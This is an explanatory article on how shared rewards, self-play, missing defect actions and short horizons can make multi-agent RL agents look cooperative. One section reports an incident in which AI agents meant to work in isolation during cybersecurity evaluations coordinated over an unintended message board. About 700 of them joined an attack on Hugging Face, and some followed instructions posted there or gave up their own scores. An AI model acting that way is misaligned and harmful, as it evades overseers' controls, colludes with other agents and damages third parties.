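# Confounds in evaluating cooperation among multi-agent learning systems

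## When do learning agents count as cooperating, and what can mislead the test?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, act in one environment and each learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Researchers use it to train teams of robots and players of games, and to model how people share pastures, water and fish. Much of this work is about whether agents that each pursue their own reward can learn to cooperate, that is, to act in ways that serve the whole group. Experiments often end with such agents earning good joint results. Sometimes the agents have learned to cooperate, but they can also earn the same results without having done so, and the difference matters when they are put in a new setting.

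### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual starting point is the social dilemma: a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does so than if all cooperate. To cooperate is to take the action that serves the group at a private cost. To defect is to take the privately better action at the group's expense. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example. Two players choose at the same moment, and each pair of choices gives them these payoffs, the row player's first:

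| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator (0).

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, paying 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, however, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) shows that the argument requires only the ordering T > R > P > S.

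The sizes of the payoffs do matter once players meet repeatedly. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly wider definition of a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. The Stag Hunt, with payoffs such as R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, has only fear, so an agent whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too. A high rate of cooperation in a Stag Hunt is therefore weak evidence that an agent would forgo a private gain.

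In early 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. When the game is repeated, a player can use a move to reward or punish what the other did before. The best-known rule for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the partner did last. Anatol Rapoport proposed it, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that it became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A player that defects once against tit-for-tat gets 5, then gets 0 in the next round before the two can cooperate again, for a total of 5 over two rounds, compared with 6 from steady cooperation.

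Tit-for-tat is the simplest conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates with those who cooperate and withdraws cooperation from those who do not. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that forgiving variants can do better, because they keep a single defection from setting off a long exchange of retaliation. Tit-for-tat is also awkward to test, because agents using it never defect first. Two of them therefore cooperate in every round, and the retaliation on which their cooperation depends never appears in the record.

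### A fishery as a game

In a fishery, today's catch changes how many fish there are tomorrow, whereas each round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma offers the same payoffs as the one before. The standard model for cases like the fishery is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. Each agent often sees only part of the state, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a Markov game in which agents gather apples. The apples regrow faster where more of them are left, and if agents strip an area bare, none regrow there for the rest of the episode (one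 play of the game, from start to reset).

A made-up fishery shows how such a game can contain a hidden dilemma. Suppose two crews fish a stock of 100 for three seasons. After each season the remaining fish double in number, up to a ceiling of 100. A restrained crew takes 25 fish a season and a greedy one takes 50. If too few fish remain, the crews share them in proportion to what each tried to take. Two restrained crews leave 50 fish every season, the stock returns to 100, and each crew ends with 75. Two greedy crews take 50 each in the first season and leave nothing to catch. When a greedy crew fishes beside a restrained one, the greedy crew ends with about 83 and the restrained crew with about 42. So T = 83, R = 75, P = 50 and S = 42, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

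Leibo and colleagues pick policies that count as cooperating and as defecting, work out what each pairing earns in the long run, and check whether those earnings satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma. A Markov game that satisfies these inequalities is a sequential social dilemma. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for larger groups, which compares what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of cooperators changes.

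The test can mislead because someone must decide which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues stress that cooperativeness in these games is a property of whole policies and a matter of degree. In practice, they set thresholds on a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam that removes its rival from the game. But a low firing rate may mean either that the agent is holding back or that apples are so plentiful that it gains nothing by firing.

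The matrix also covers only the policies that someone put into it. A crew that held back for two seasons and took 50 in the third would earn 100 beside a restrained partner, more than any entry above. Careful auditors therefore search for an agent's best response, the policy that earns it the most against the others' given policies. The motives also depend on the length of the episode. With a fourth season, R rises to 100 while T stays at 83, so between these two policies greed is no longer a motive and only fear remains.

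### How the agents learn

Nobody tells a reinforcement learner which action is right. In Q-learning, the method behind both the apple-gathering and the beam-firing agents, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it compares this estimate with a better-informed figure: the reward r it has just received, plus the value of the best action it knows in the new situation s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that figure:

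Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

For each step of delay, the agent multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward of 3 two steps away counts as 2.43. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally takes a random one to learn about alternatives. The rule has no term for other agents, so each learner treats them as part of the environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

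In the two experiments just mentioned, every agent has its own network and learns separately. Many others use self-play, where a policy trains or is tested against copies of itself, or shared parameters, where one network or value table controls several agents. These methods are convenient, but they change what an agent can experience. Two copies of a deterministic policy that see the same thing always make the same move, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they can only both cooperate (3, 3) or both defect (1, 1). Unless exploration makes them differ, neither ever receives the temptation payoff of 5.

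### Three claims under one word

"The agents cooperate" can describe an outcome, meaning that the agents did well together. It can also describe a disposition, meaning something in an agent's policy that carries over to situations it did not meet in training, with other partners or stakes. Or it can describe a mechanism that makes defection unprofitable, so that even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate.

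A disposition to cooperate and a mechanism that sustains cooperation can each exist without the other. An agent that cooperates unconditionally has the disposition but supplies no mechanism, so any partner can earn 5 a round by defecting against it. A selfish learner facing tit-for-tat lacks the disposition. It cooperates because tit-for-tat retaliates against defection, and it would do better to defect if the retaliation stopped. The mechanism may also lie outside the players. Baumann adds a planning agent that hands out extra rewards and punishments, and reports that cooperation continues after the planning agent is removed in some games but depends on its presence in others. He also points out that no learning rule can reach a cooperative outcome with a partner that always defects. A joint score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether an agent is disposed to cooperate.

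Published definitions don't always distinguish the three. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) defines cooperative policies only by outcome, as those that maximise the sum of the two players' expected rewards. It then notes that other policies, which cooperate during play and also prevent exploitation, can earn the same payoffs. Reciprocating requires information about earlier moves, which allows a simple first check on any claim about reciprocity. If the agents have no memory and their observations contain no information about earlier moves, reciprocity cannot be what sustains their cooperation, however good the scores.

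### How far the usual measures reach

When agents' interests partly conflict, nearly everyone reports the collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode. Du and colleagues otherwise find little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and many measures that fit only one task, such as the amount of waste that agents clear from a river. Two of the more widely used measures come from Perolat and colleagues. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when all agents earn the same. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards; a late average suggests that they did not use everything up at the start. In matrix games, researchers can also measure the share of moves that are cooperative.

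Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs above, give the following:

| Pair of agents | Collective return | Cooperative moves | Equality | Sustainability (mean round of reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional cooperators | 60 | 100% | 1 | 5.5 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 60 | 100% | 1 | 5.5 |
| Two agents with no defect action | 60 | 100% | 1 | 5.5 |
| Two unconditional defectors | 20 | 0% | 1 | 5.5 |

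The top three rows are identical, although the agents in them have very little in common. (Equality and sustainability do not even separate cooperation from defection here, because two steady defectors also earn equal rewards in every round. Sustainability does better in the fishery, where restrained crews catch their fish in season 2 on average and greedy ones in season 1.)

Replacing one member of each pair with a player that always defects distinguishes tit-for-tat from both an unconditional cooperator and an agent with no defect action. Against either of those two, the defector earns 50 over the ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 once and then 1 nine times, for a total of 14, well below the 30 that cooperation would have earned. A player that knows when the game ends can still exploit tit-for-tat by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, which earns 32. The replacement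 doesn't distinguish the unconditional cooperator from the agent that cannot defect. To do that, someone has to add the missing action, let the agent learn what that action earns, and see what it chooses.

Trained agents in richer environments raise the same difficulty. In the apple-gathering game, agents moving at random at the start of training already collected close to the highest total they would ever reach, and they left the stock healthy. The stock stayed healthy only because they were bad at harvesting, and it collapsed once they became good at it.

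### Confounds

A confound in evaluating cooperation is a feature of the training or the test that would produce cooperative-looking results even if the agents had not learned to cooperate. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the agents have learned to cooperate, and that agents who have learned it get a high joint score nine times in ten. If agents who have not learned it get that score one time in ten, a high score raises the probability of learned cooperation to 90 per cent. If a confound lets agents who have not learned it score high nine times in ten as well, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Repeating the test does not help, because every run contains the same confound.

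Four confounds matter most. With a hidden shared reward, each agent's training signal includes the other agents' gains, so cooperating is the selfish choice. With a favourable network, cooperators interact mostly with each other, so they do well even though they would fail against defectors if all agents mixed freely. If agents cannot defect, because the environment lacks the action or they never discovered it, a test can only record cooperation. With a short horizon, the test or the training run ends before defection benefits the defector, or before the agents learn that it does.

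A confounded result can still be useful. Someone who runs a fleet of warehouse robots may well give them a shared reward on purpose, and has little reason to care how they would behave without it. The result becomes misleading when people use it to predict behaviour in new settings. If both boats in the fishery have nets that hold only 25 fish, even the greediest crews will end three seasons with 75 fish each and a full stock. That is a good outcome for the harbour, but anyone who concludes that the crews have learned restraint will expect the stock to survive larger nets. With nets that hold 50, the crews wipe out the stock in one season.

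## Are the agents rewarded for one another's success?

Suppose the two crews in the fishery pool their catch and split it equally. If one crew is greedy and the other holds back, the greedy crew lands 83 fish and the other lands 42, but each has 62.5 after the split. If both hold back, each has 75. Restraint is now the better choice even for a crew that cares only about how many fish it gets. An observer who didn't know about the split might conclude that the crews had learned to cooperate.

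Multi-agent learning researchers set up splits like this all the time, often on purpose and sometimes without noticing. A learning agent pursues whatever reward its update rule contains, so an evaluator has to find out which agents' success raises that reward.

### How large a share is enough?

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, let each agent receive a fraction 1 − s of its own payoff and a fraction s of its partner's. The agent's reward is then:

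| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 5s |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5s | 1 |

Cooperating yields a higher reward than defecting once s exceeds 0.2 if the partner defects, and once s exceeds 0.4 if the partner cooperates. Above 0.4, cooperation is therefore dominant, the better move whatever the partner does, and a perfectly selfish learner will cooperate.

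Smaller shares, between 0.2 and 0.4, can also produce cooperation. In this range, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of the other's move, so two selfish learners can settle into a pattern where one cooperates and the other defects. In the original payoffs, such a pair together earns 5 a round, compared with 2 for mutual defection. An evaluator who expected both agents to defect would find that half the moves were cooperative, solely because of the sharing.

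The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the fishery, any share above one fifth of the partner's catch is enough. Most environments that interest researchers have no payoff matrix from which to calculate the threshold, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training agents. Every agent keeps a fixed fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest fraction that agents can keep while each still does best by cooperating. For the standard dilemma, it is 0.6. The lowest possible level for n agents is 1/n, at which everyone receives the group's average reward.

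A public goods game shows why larger groups need more sharing. Each of n players can put a dollar into a fund, which the game multiplies by k and divides equally among all of them. A player gains by contributing only if it keeps less than k/n of its reward and shares the rest. With a multiplier of 2, four players must each keep less than half of their reward, and ten players must each keep less than a fifth.

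To estimate the level in richer games, Willis and colleagues first trained agents to be selfish. They gave each agent its own network, let it keep all the reward it earned, and added players one at a time until the environment was full. Then they lowered the fraction kept in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Their estimate is the largest fraction at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test, because the agents must unlearn over-harvesting.

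In Commons Harvest, a seven-agent apple-gathering game similar to Perolat and colleagues', the group collected 295 apples on average when agents kept 33 per cent of their reward and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. The self-interest level therefore lies between 0.29 and 0.33. When agents keep 29 per cent, another agent's apple is worth two fifths as much to them as their own. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, the level lies between 0.25 and 0.29.

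Before the exchange began, recordings from Clean Up show three agents cleaning the river at the start of an episode and leaving to pick apples as soon as any appeared. After it began, one of them cleaned full-time and harvested nothing. This agent was receiving part of the reward for every apple the others picked, so it gained from cleaning even though its behavior looked like a sacrifice.

Agents can also do well together without sharing rewards. In Commons Harvest, when two to four agents each kept their whole reward, the orchard stayed healthy in all five seeds, because a harvester in a small group bears much of the future loss from its own overharvesting. The stock collapsed only with five or more agents. In a third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help at all. Some mushrooms reward the whole group, and eating one makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent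 benefits later when the others eat them. Willis and colleagues found that agents were generally better off with cooperative policies even if they cared only about themselves. Learners that met all their partners at once never discovered this and ate almost nothing but the selfish kind, so their apparent defection was a failure to learn.

Sharing reward can affect cooperation even when agents share less than the estimated self-interest level requires. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had never met a partner, groups that kept slightly more of their own reward than that level also came to cooperate, but more slowly. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a modest amount of sharing just because it falls short of a published threshold.

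### Sharing that nobody announces

The explicit way to share rewards is a team reward, which gives every agent the group's total. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) note that cooperative multi-agent learning commonly uses one (*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*). A team reward isn't misleading as long as the experimenter reports it. Sharing becomes a problem when it enters through a detail of the implementation.

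Researchers can easily reward agents for one another's success by accident when they average returns. Averaging two agents' returns to plot a learning curve doesn't affect training. But if the same average is used in the update, each agent receives half of its partner's payoff, which is above the threshold of 0.4. The paper then describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the agents have learned a game in which cooperation is dominant.

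A central critic can have the same effect. A critic is the part of a learning algorithm that estimates future reward, so that the agent can tell whether an action turned out better than expected. During training, a central critic bases its estimate on the observations and actions of all the agents. If each agent has an estimate of its own return, this shares information without changing the incentives. Many algorithms instead fit a single estimate to the group's total return, so every agent learns from everyone's success. Both designs are called central critics, so an evaluator has to check which return the critic predicts.

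Reward sharing can also enter through an agent's model of its partner. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, object that access to other agents' rewards implicitly adds cooperation to a setting. In their method, an agent observes only its own reward. It predicts how the partner will reply, swaps the two roles in its own value estimate to guess how well the partner is doing, and adds that guess, weighted by α, to its own value. In the standard dilemma, with the partner's move held fixed, cooperation is dominant when α is above 2/3. This is equivalent to the threshold s = 0.4, since 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

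These agents pass no reward to one another, but Morri and colleagues describe the cooperative policy as maximising an approximation of joint welfare. (The full method also learns an adversarial policy, which subtracts the guess, and switches between the two.) Someone who inspected only the environment's reward function would see only private rewards.

A more direct check is to take a recorded episode, change only agent A's reward at one step, and recompute the updates. If the credit for agent B's actions changes, either B is learning from A's success or some step, such as rescaling, is mixing their rewards.

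### One policy, two copies

Sharing is hardest to see when one policy controls both players. Let that policy cooperate with probability p, and let two copies play the standard dilemma once, each drawing its move independently. On average a copy earns

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This rises from 1 when the policy never cooperates to 3 when it always does, and its slope, 3 − 2p, is positive for every p from 0 to 1. A policy updated along this slope learns to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, which has no later rounds for retaliation.

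If the two agents have separate policies, each controls only its own probability of cooperating. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns 1 − p + 4q − pq against a partner that cooperates with probability q. The slope of this payoff in p is −(1 + q), which is negative for any q, so both agents learn to defect.

The difference comes from one term, the effect of the second copy's cooperation on the first copy's reward. When two copies share p, raising p makes both cooperate more. The first copy's added cooperation lowers its own reward at a rate of 1 + p, while the second copy's raises the first's reward at a rate of 4 − p. Because the game is symmetric, the second copy also gains at a rate of 4 − p when the first cooperates more. The update in effect adds the partner's gain to the agent's own reward at full weight.

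Shared parameters alone do not make the agents learn to cooperate. If the programmer credits each copy's return only to that copy's own actions, each copy contributes a slope of −(1 + p), and the shared policy learns to defect. A policy-gradient method makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. With such a method, the two programs can differ only in whether the first player's return also multiplies the term for the second player's action.

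The result also depends on the copies drawing their moves independently. If a single random draw decides both moves, the copies always make the same move and earn 1 + 2p on average, so training favours cooperation even when it credits each copy only for its own action.

| Set-up | Slope that the update follows | The policy learns to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | −(1 + q) | defect |
| Shared policy, each return credited to the copy's own action | −(1 + p) | defect |
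| Shared policy, return credited to both copies' actions | 3 − 2p | cooperate |
| Shared policy, one draw for both moves | 2 | cooperate |

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent that learns to reply as profitably as it can to the agent's policy. It also adds a self-play term that deliberately uses the first player's return to weight the updates for both players' actions. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this gives, up to a constant factor, the same expected update as two agents that both maximise the sum of their rewards. Swapping the players' names turns any course of play into an equally likely one, so both copies expect the same return, and replacing the first player's return with half the sum of the two returns leaves the expected update unchanged. In a zero-sum game, where one player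 gains exactly what the other loses, the sum is always zero, so the self-play term has no effect.

They also trained agents without the self-play term. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with the term learned tit-for-tat, while agents trained without it learned to defect in the first round and copy the partner afterwards, so two of them defect against each other for the whole game. The result was similar in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid and each can take coins that belong to the other. Agents trained with the term earned 0.33 against themselves, almost the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earn, while agents trained without it did not cooperate with themselves.

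The shared reward explains why these agents open with cooperation, but not their retaliation, which the six-round agents learned even without the self-play term. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that training both agents only on the collective return would produce constant cooperation, which gives a partner no reason to reciprocate.

### Self-play without shared credit

The learners in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) are not rewarded for one another's success. One table of Q-values controls both players, and each player sees both moves from the previous round. The update uses only the first player's action and reward. Bertrand and colleagues prove that these learners can go from always defecting to a cooperative rule called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, even though the one-shot calculation might suggest that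 they must defect. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

At the start both players defect, and each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting towards its true, low value. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started high and neither player has tested it, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two. Because both players read the same table, they switch to cooperation in the same round, and the table is updated with the reward for mutual cooperation. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until the estimate for continuing to cooperate is higher, and the pair settles into the Pavlov strategy.

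The proof requires optimistic starting values, a small learning rate and little exploration. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, no run learned to cooperate when agents explored a fifth of the time. Pavlov also requires a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P). In the standard matrix this ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which no discount factor exceeds. A player that defects once against a Pavlov partner gets 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, which is the same total as two rounds of cooperation but with most of it coming sooner. Bertrand and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 and payoffs that made defection less tempting.

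This cooperation is not simply an artefact, because Pavlov is an equilibrium where the condition holds and exploration is rare, so a player that deviates from it loses. It is doubtful, however, that separate learners would reach it in the same way, since nothing in their design would make them switch in the same round. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis, but cite earlier simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time. Cooperation can also collapse despite a shared policy, as in deep Q-learning when agents interact on a network. Training again with a separate table for each player, each with different starting values, would show how much the shared table contributes.

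### Keep the game, change the reward

Reward ablation is a more general test for shared reward. The evaluator keeps the environment and its payoffs unchanged, retrains the agents so that each receives only its own payoff, and compares their behavior with that of the original agents. The agents must be retrained because a frozen policy no longer learns from rewards, so changing the rewards at test time would usually have no effect.

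*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents a platform built around this comparison. Its twenty environments model relationships in which parties cooperate and compete at once, such as Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens. The payoffs are fixed, and the user chooses among three ways of turning them into rewards. Private reward gives each agent its own payoff. Integrated reward adds the other agents' payoffs, each weighted by how much the agent depends on that partner. Cooperative reward gives all agents a shared reward. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment under each type of reward, with seven random seeds.

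The choice of reward changed which algorithms performed best. In an environment modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner beat the best method with centralised training by 8.1 per cent under private reward. It lost to that method by 1.7 per cent under integrated reward and 3.5 per cent under cooperative reward. The leading type of algorithm changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 environments. A claim that one algorithm cooperates better than another may therefore hold only for the reward used to test them.

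Pant and Yu also report "implicit cooperation". In environments where each agent can leave the work to the others, independent learners kept cooperating at a level of 35 to 45 per cent throughout the episode, although a naive analysis predicts free-riding. The agents were trained on integrated reward, which includes their partners' payoffs, and Pant and Yu attribute the cooperation to those payoffs. The free-riding prediction applies to agents that receive only their own payoffs, so the result doesn't show selfish agents cooperating more than their Nash equilibrium allows. As further evidence, Pant and Yu report that one independent learner, ISAC, earned 0.62 to 1.29 per cent more than the best policy that always repeats the same action. This shows that ISAC is good at maximising the integrated reward, but not that it would give up a private gain.

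To measure how much the sharing contributes, Pant and Yu subtract the return under private reward from the return under integrated reward and divide by the latter. The median is 59.7 per cent in the collective-action environments and 24.2 per cent in those built around trust. These figures could mislead if each return is measured in the reward the agent trained on. Two agents that always cooperate in the standard dilemma each earn 3 a round under private reward. If each also receives half of its partner's payoff, they each earn 4.5, and the formula gives a contribution of one third although neither agent has changed its moves. Comparing the share of cooperative moves, or the private payoffs under both rewards, avoids the problem.

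Changing whose success counts can also change the size of the reward, which may itself disrupt learning. In a six-agent environment modelled on the Apache open-source project, three algorithms broke down numerically in every run under integrated and cooperative reward, while 35 of their 39 runs under private reward finished normally. Pant and Yu could not tell whether the cause was the link between agents' payoffs, the greater variance of the combined reward or its larger scale. A careful ablation therefore keeps the rewards at a similar scale, for instance by averaging payoffs instead of adding them.

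### When a shared reward is not enough

Agents that share a reward have a reason to learn to cooperate, but they often fail to learn it in the small grid world that Malenfant and Richards built for *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents each have a locked door, and there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To get the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it so that the other can pick it up. The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, but an agent that finds it can't tell whether its partner held it before, which is why Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift.

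They tested nine algorithms, several of them designed for teams with a common reward. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Most of the specialised algorithms almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When each agent could also see its own last action, simple policy-gradient agents did much better than random, while the specialised algorithms still failed. Adding a term to the policy-gradient update then made success more reliable.

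Willis and colleagues also had trouble with team rewards. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that each received the group's average reward collected fewer apples in total than one agent alone in the same orchard, so they would have collected more if six of them had stayed away from the apples.

A joint reward can sometimes train a shared policy towards a worse outcome for the team. Casheekar and Tangirala analyse a team in which any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting. Completed tasks earn the team a total of B, and staying silent costs it D in expected fines and other losses. If k agents witness each task and each independently stays silent with the same probability p, the team expects Bpᵏ − Dp. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, universal reporting earns 0, which is better than the −0.5 from universal silence. Near universal silence, however, the slope with respect to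 p is kB − D = 2.5, because it includes the benefit of each task once for each of the four witnesses. The slope is positive wherever p is above about 0.72, so following it from any such starting point moves the policy towards silence.

This makes some results of a reward ablation more informative than others. If cooperation disappears when the agents stop sharing rewards, and learning has not broken down, then the cooperation depended on the sharing. But if agents fail to cooperate even when they share a reward, they may not have learned how, so the failure is weak evidence about whether they are disposed to cooperate.

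### Agents that gave up their own scores

In July 2026, agents built on several of OpenAI's models were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity evaluations, but some began to communicate through an unintended message board. According to Casheekar and Tangirala's summary of findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR also documented agents that gave up their own evaluation score to obtain information for the group. The evaluations gave the agents separate tasks, so no shared reward in the evaluation explains this behaviour.

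An agent might sacrifice its own success to help others because it was trained earlier with a shared reward. According to one hypothesis, OpenAI had trained copies of the model together and rewarded each copy for the group's total. Suppose five agents each work on a problem, and each receives a reward equal to the group's number of correct answers. One agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving its own problem, but by abandoning it can raise the other four agents' chances from 20 to 40 per cent each. This adds 0.8 expected correct answers and removes 0.5, so every agent's expected reward rises by 0.3. A model that learned to do this in training might keep doing it in an evaluation where it no longer increases the model's reward.

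OpenAI has confirmed that it trains systems of several agents that communicate while working on the same task. It has also said that some agents without communication tools found ways to collaborate during training, and that it believes this behaviour generalised from the multi-agent training. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because agents can train together without sharing a reward. A subordinate agent that only reports to a coordinator may have no score of its own, so such training would not directly teach it to sacrifice one.

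Training in such a subordinate role could still have taught the agents to follow instructions they find in their surroundings. An agent with that habit might drop its own task to follow an instruction on the board, without weighing what the group would gain. Multi-agent training may also favor a general tendency to help others when doing so takes little effort, even if each agent receives only its own reward, because groups of helpful agents solve more problems.

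These explanations lead to different predictions. If group reward is the cause, agents should give up their scores when they expect the group to gain more than they lose, whether or not anyone asks. If the cause is a habit of following instructions, a request should be enough even when the group gains little. METR's account appears to include both kinds of behaviour. Some agents treated assignments on the board as orders, while others acted on their own initiative and gave altruistic reasons. Reading the transcripts further would be less informative than a reward ablation, which would involve training the same model on the same multi-agent tasks with individual rewards only and seeing whether the sacrifices stop.

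## Could the agents have defected, and would it have paid?

Agents that share no reward can still look restrained because they have no real opportunity to be greedy. Suppose a fishing crew lands 25 fish a season where a greedier crew would land 50. The crew may be sparing the stock, but its catch records would be the same if its net held only 25 fish, if the harbour paid for no more than 25, or if the crew were too clumsy to haul in a full net. They would also be the same if the crew could land 50 but had never tried, because it settled into a routine in its first week.

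Each obstacle needs a different test:

| Why the agent does not defect | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The harmful action does not exist | Replace one agent with a script that tries to harm the others. If nothing works, add a harmful action and retrain |
| The action exists but does not pay | Let defectors play against cooperators and compare what each earns |
| The action pays, but the agent lacks the skill | Train or instruct the same kind of agent to defect, and check that it can |
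| The agent has the skill but never tried the action in training | Count how often the action occurred in training, then give the agent experience of it and let it go on learning |

It makes sense to work down the table in order, since an agent's skill at defecting hardly matters if defecting wouldn't increase its reward. Reading the list of available actions is not enough to tell whether agents can defect. In an apple orchard, for example, no action is labelled "overharvest", and an agent does the damage by walking onto too many apples. A script that grabs everything in reach will usually show within a few episodes whether one agent can make the others worse off.

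### When cooperating is simply the better move

An early experiment shows how strongly payoffs alone can determine the outcome. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents in a repeated game where mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. Defecting on a cooperator paid w, and cooperating with a defector paid −1.5w. When w is above 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

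The conditions favoured cooperation. Every game began as if both players had just cooperated, and had only a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The agents could see both moves from the previous round, so they could learn tit-for-tat or Pavlov.

Lerer and Peysakhovich report that cooperation emerged robustly only when it was the dominant action, which they place at w below 0. With w = −1, for example, a player that defects on a cooperator loses 1 when it could have gained 1, and a player that cooperates with a defector gets 1.5 instead of 0. Nobody has a reason to defect, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. (The caption to their graph also calls cooperation dominant at w = 0.5. That is a Stag Hunt, because a player facing a defector still prefers 0 to −0.75, but there too nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator.)

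The result does not hold for all self-play, since Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners reached Pavlov in a true dilemma, given optimistic starting values and little exploration. But an evaluator who saw only the cooperation rates from Lerer and Peysakhovich's runs might think that some agents had learned to cooperate and others had not, even though the only difference between them was w.

### Measuring the payoffs

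The payoff table that defines a matrix game shows whether an agent gets more reward by defecting. A Markov game doesn't come with such a table, so researchers have to estimate one by playing cooperating and defecting policies against each other in every combination and averaging the rewards. The result is called an empirical payoff matrix.

Leibo and colleagues did this for two games. In Gathering, their beam-firing game, an agent can remove its rival for a while by hitting it twice. The hits earn nothing, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. They got cooperators by training agents where apples were plentiful and removals short, and defectors by training agents where apples were scarce and removals long. They then repeatedly drew policies from the two groups and matched them for an episode, until the averages settled.

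They built a separate matrix for each combination of apple supply and removal time. Some combinations were not social dilemmas, and most of those that were dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more for catching prey together than alone, the settings produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. In Chicken, greed is the only motive to defect. A researcher who shows that Gathering is a dilemma at one setting therefore can't assume that agents who cooperate at another setting faced the same temptation to defect.

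Agents did not learn to defect when apples were very abundant, even if they weighted future rewards heavily. The apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained no extra apples by removing its rival.

In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained on their own reward learned to take every coin, and agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour.

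A third policy, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. When the total passes a threshold, it defects for long enough to cost the partner more than that, and then returns to cooperating. The table gives the average reward of the player named on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner plays approximate tit-for-tat |
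|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
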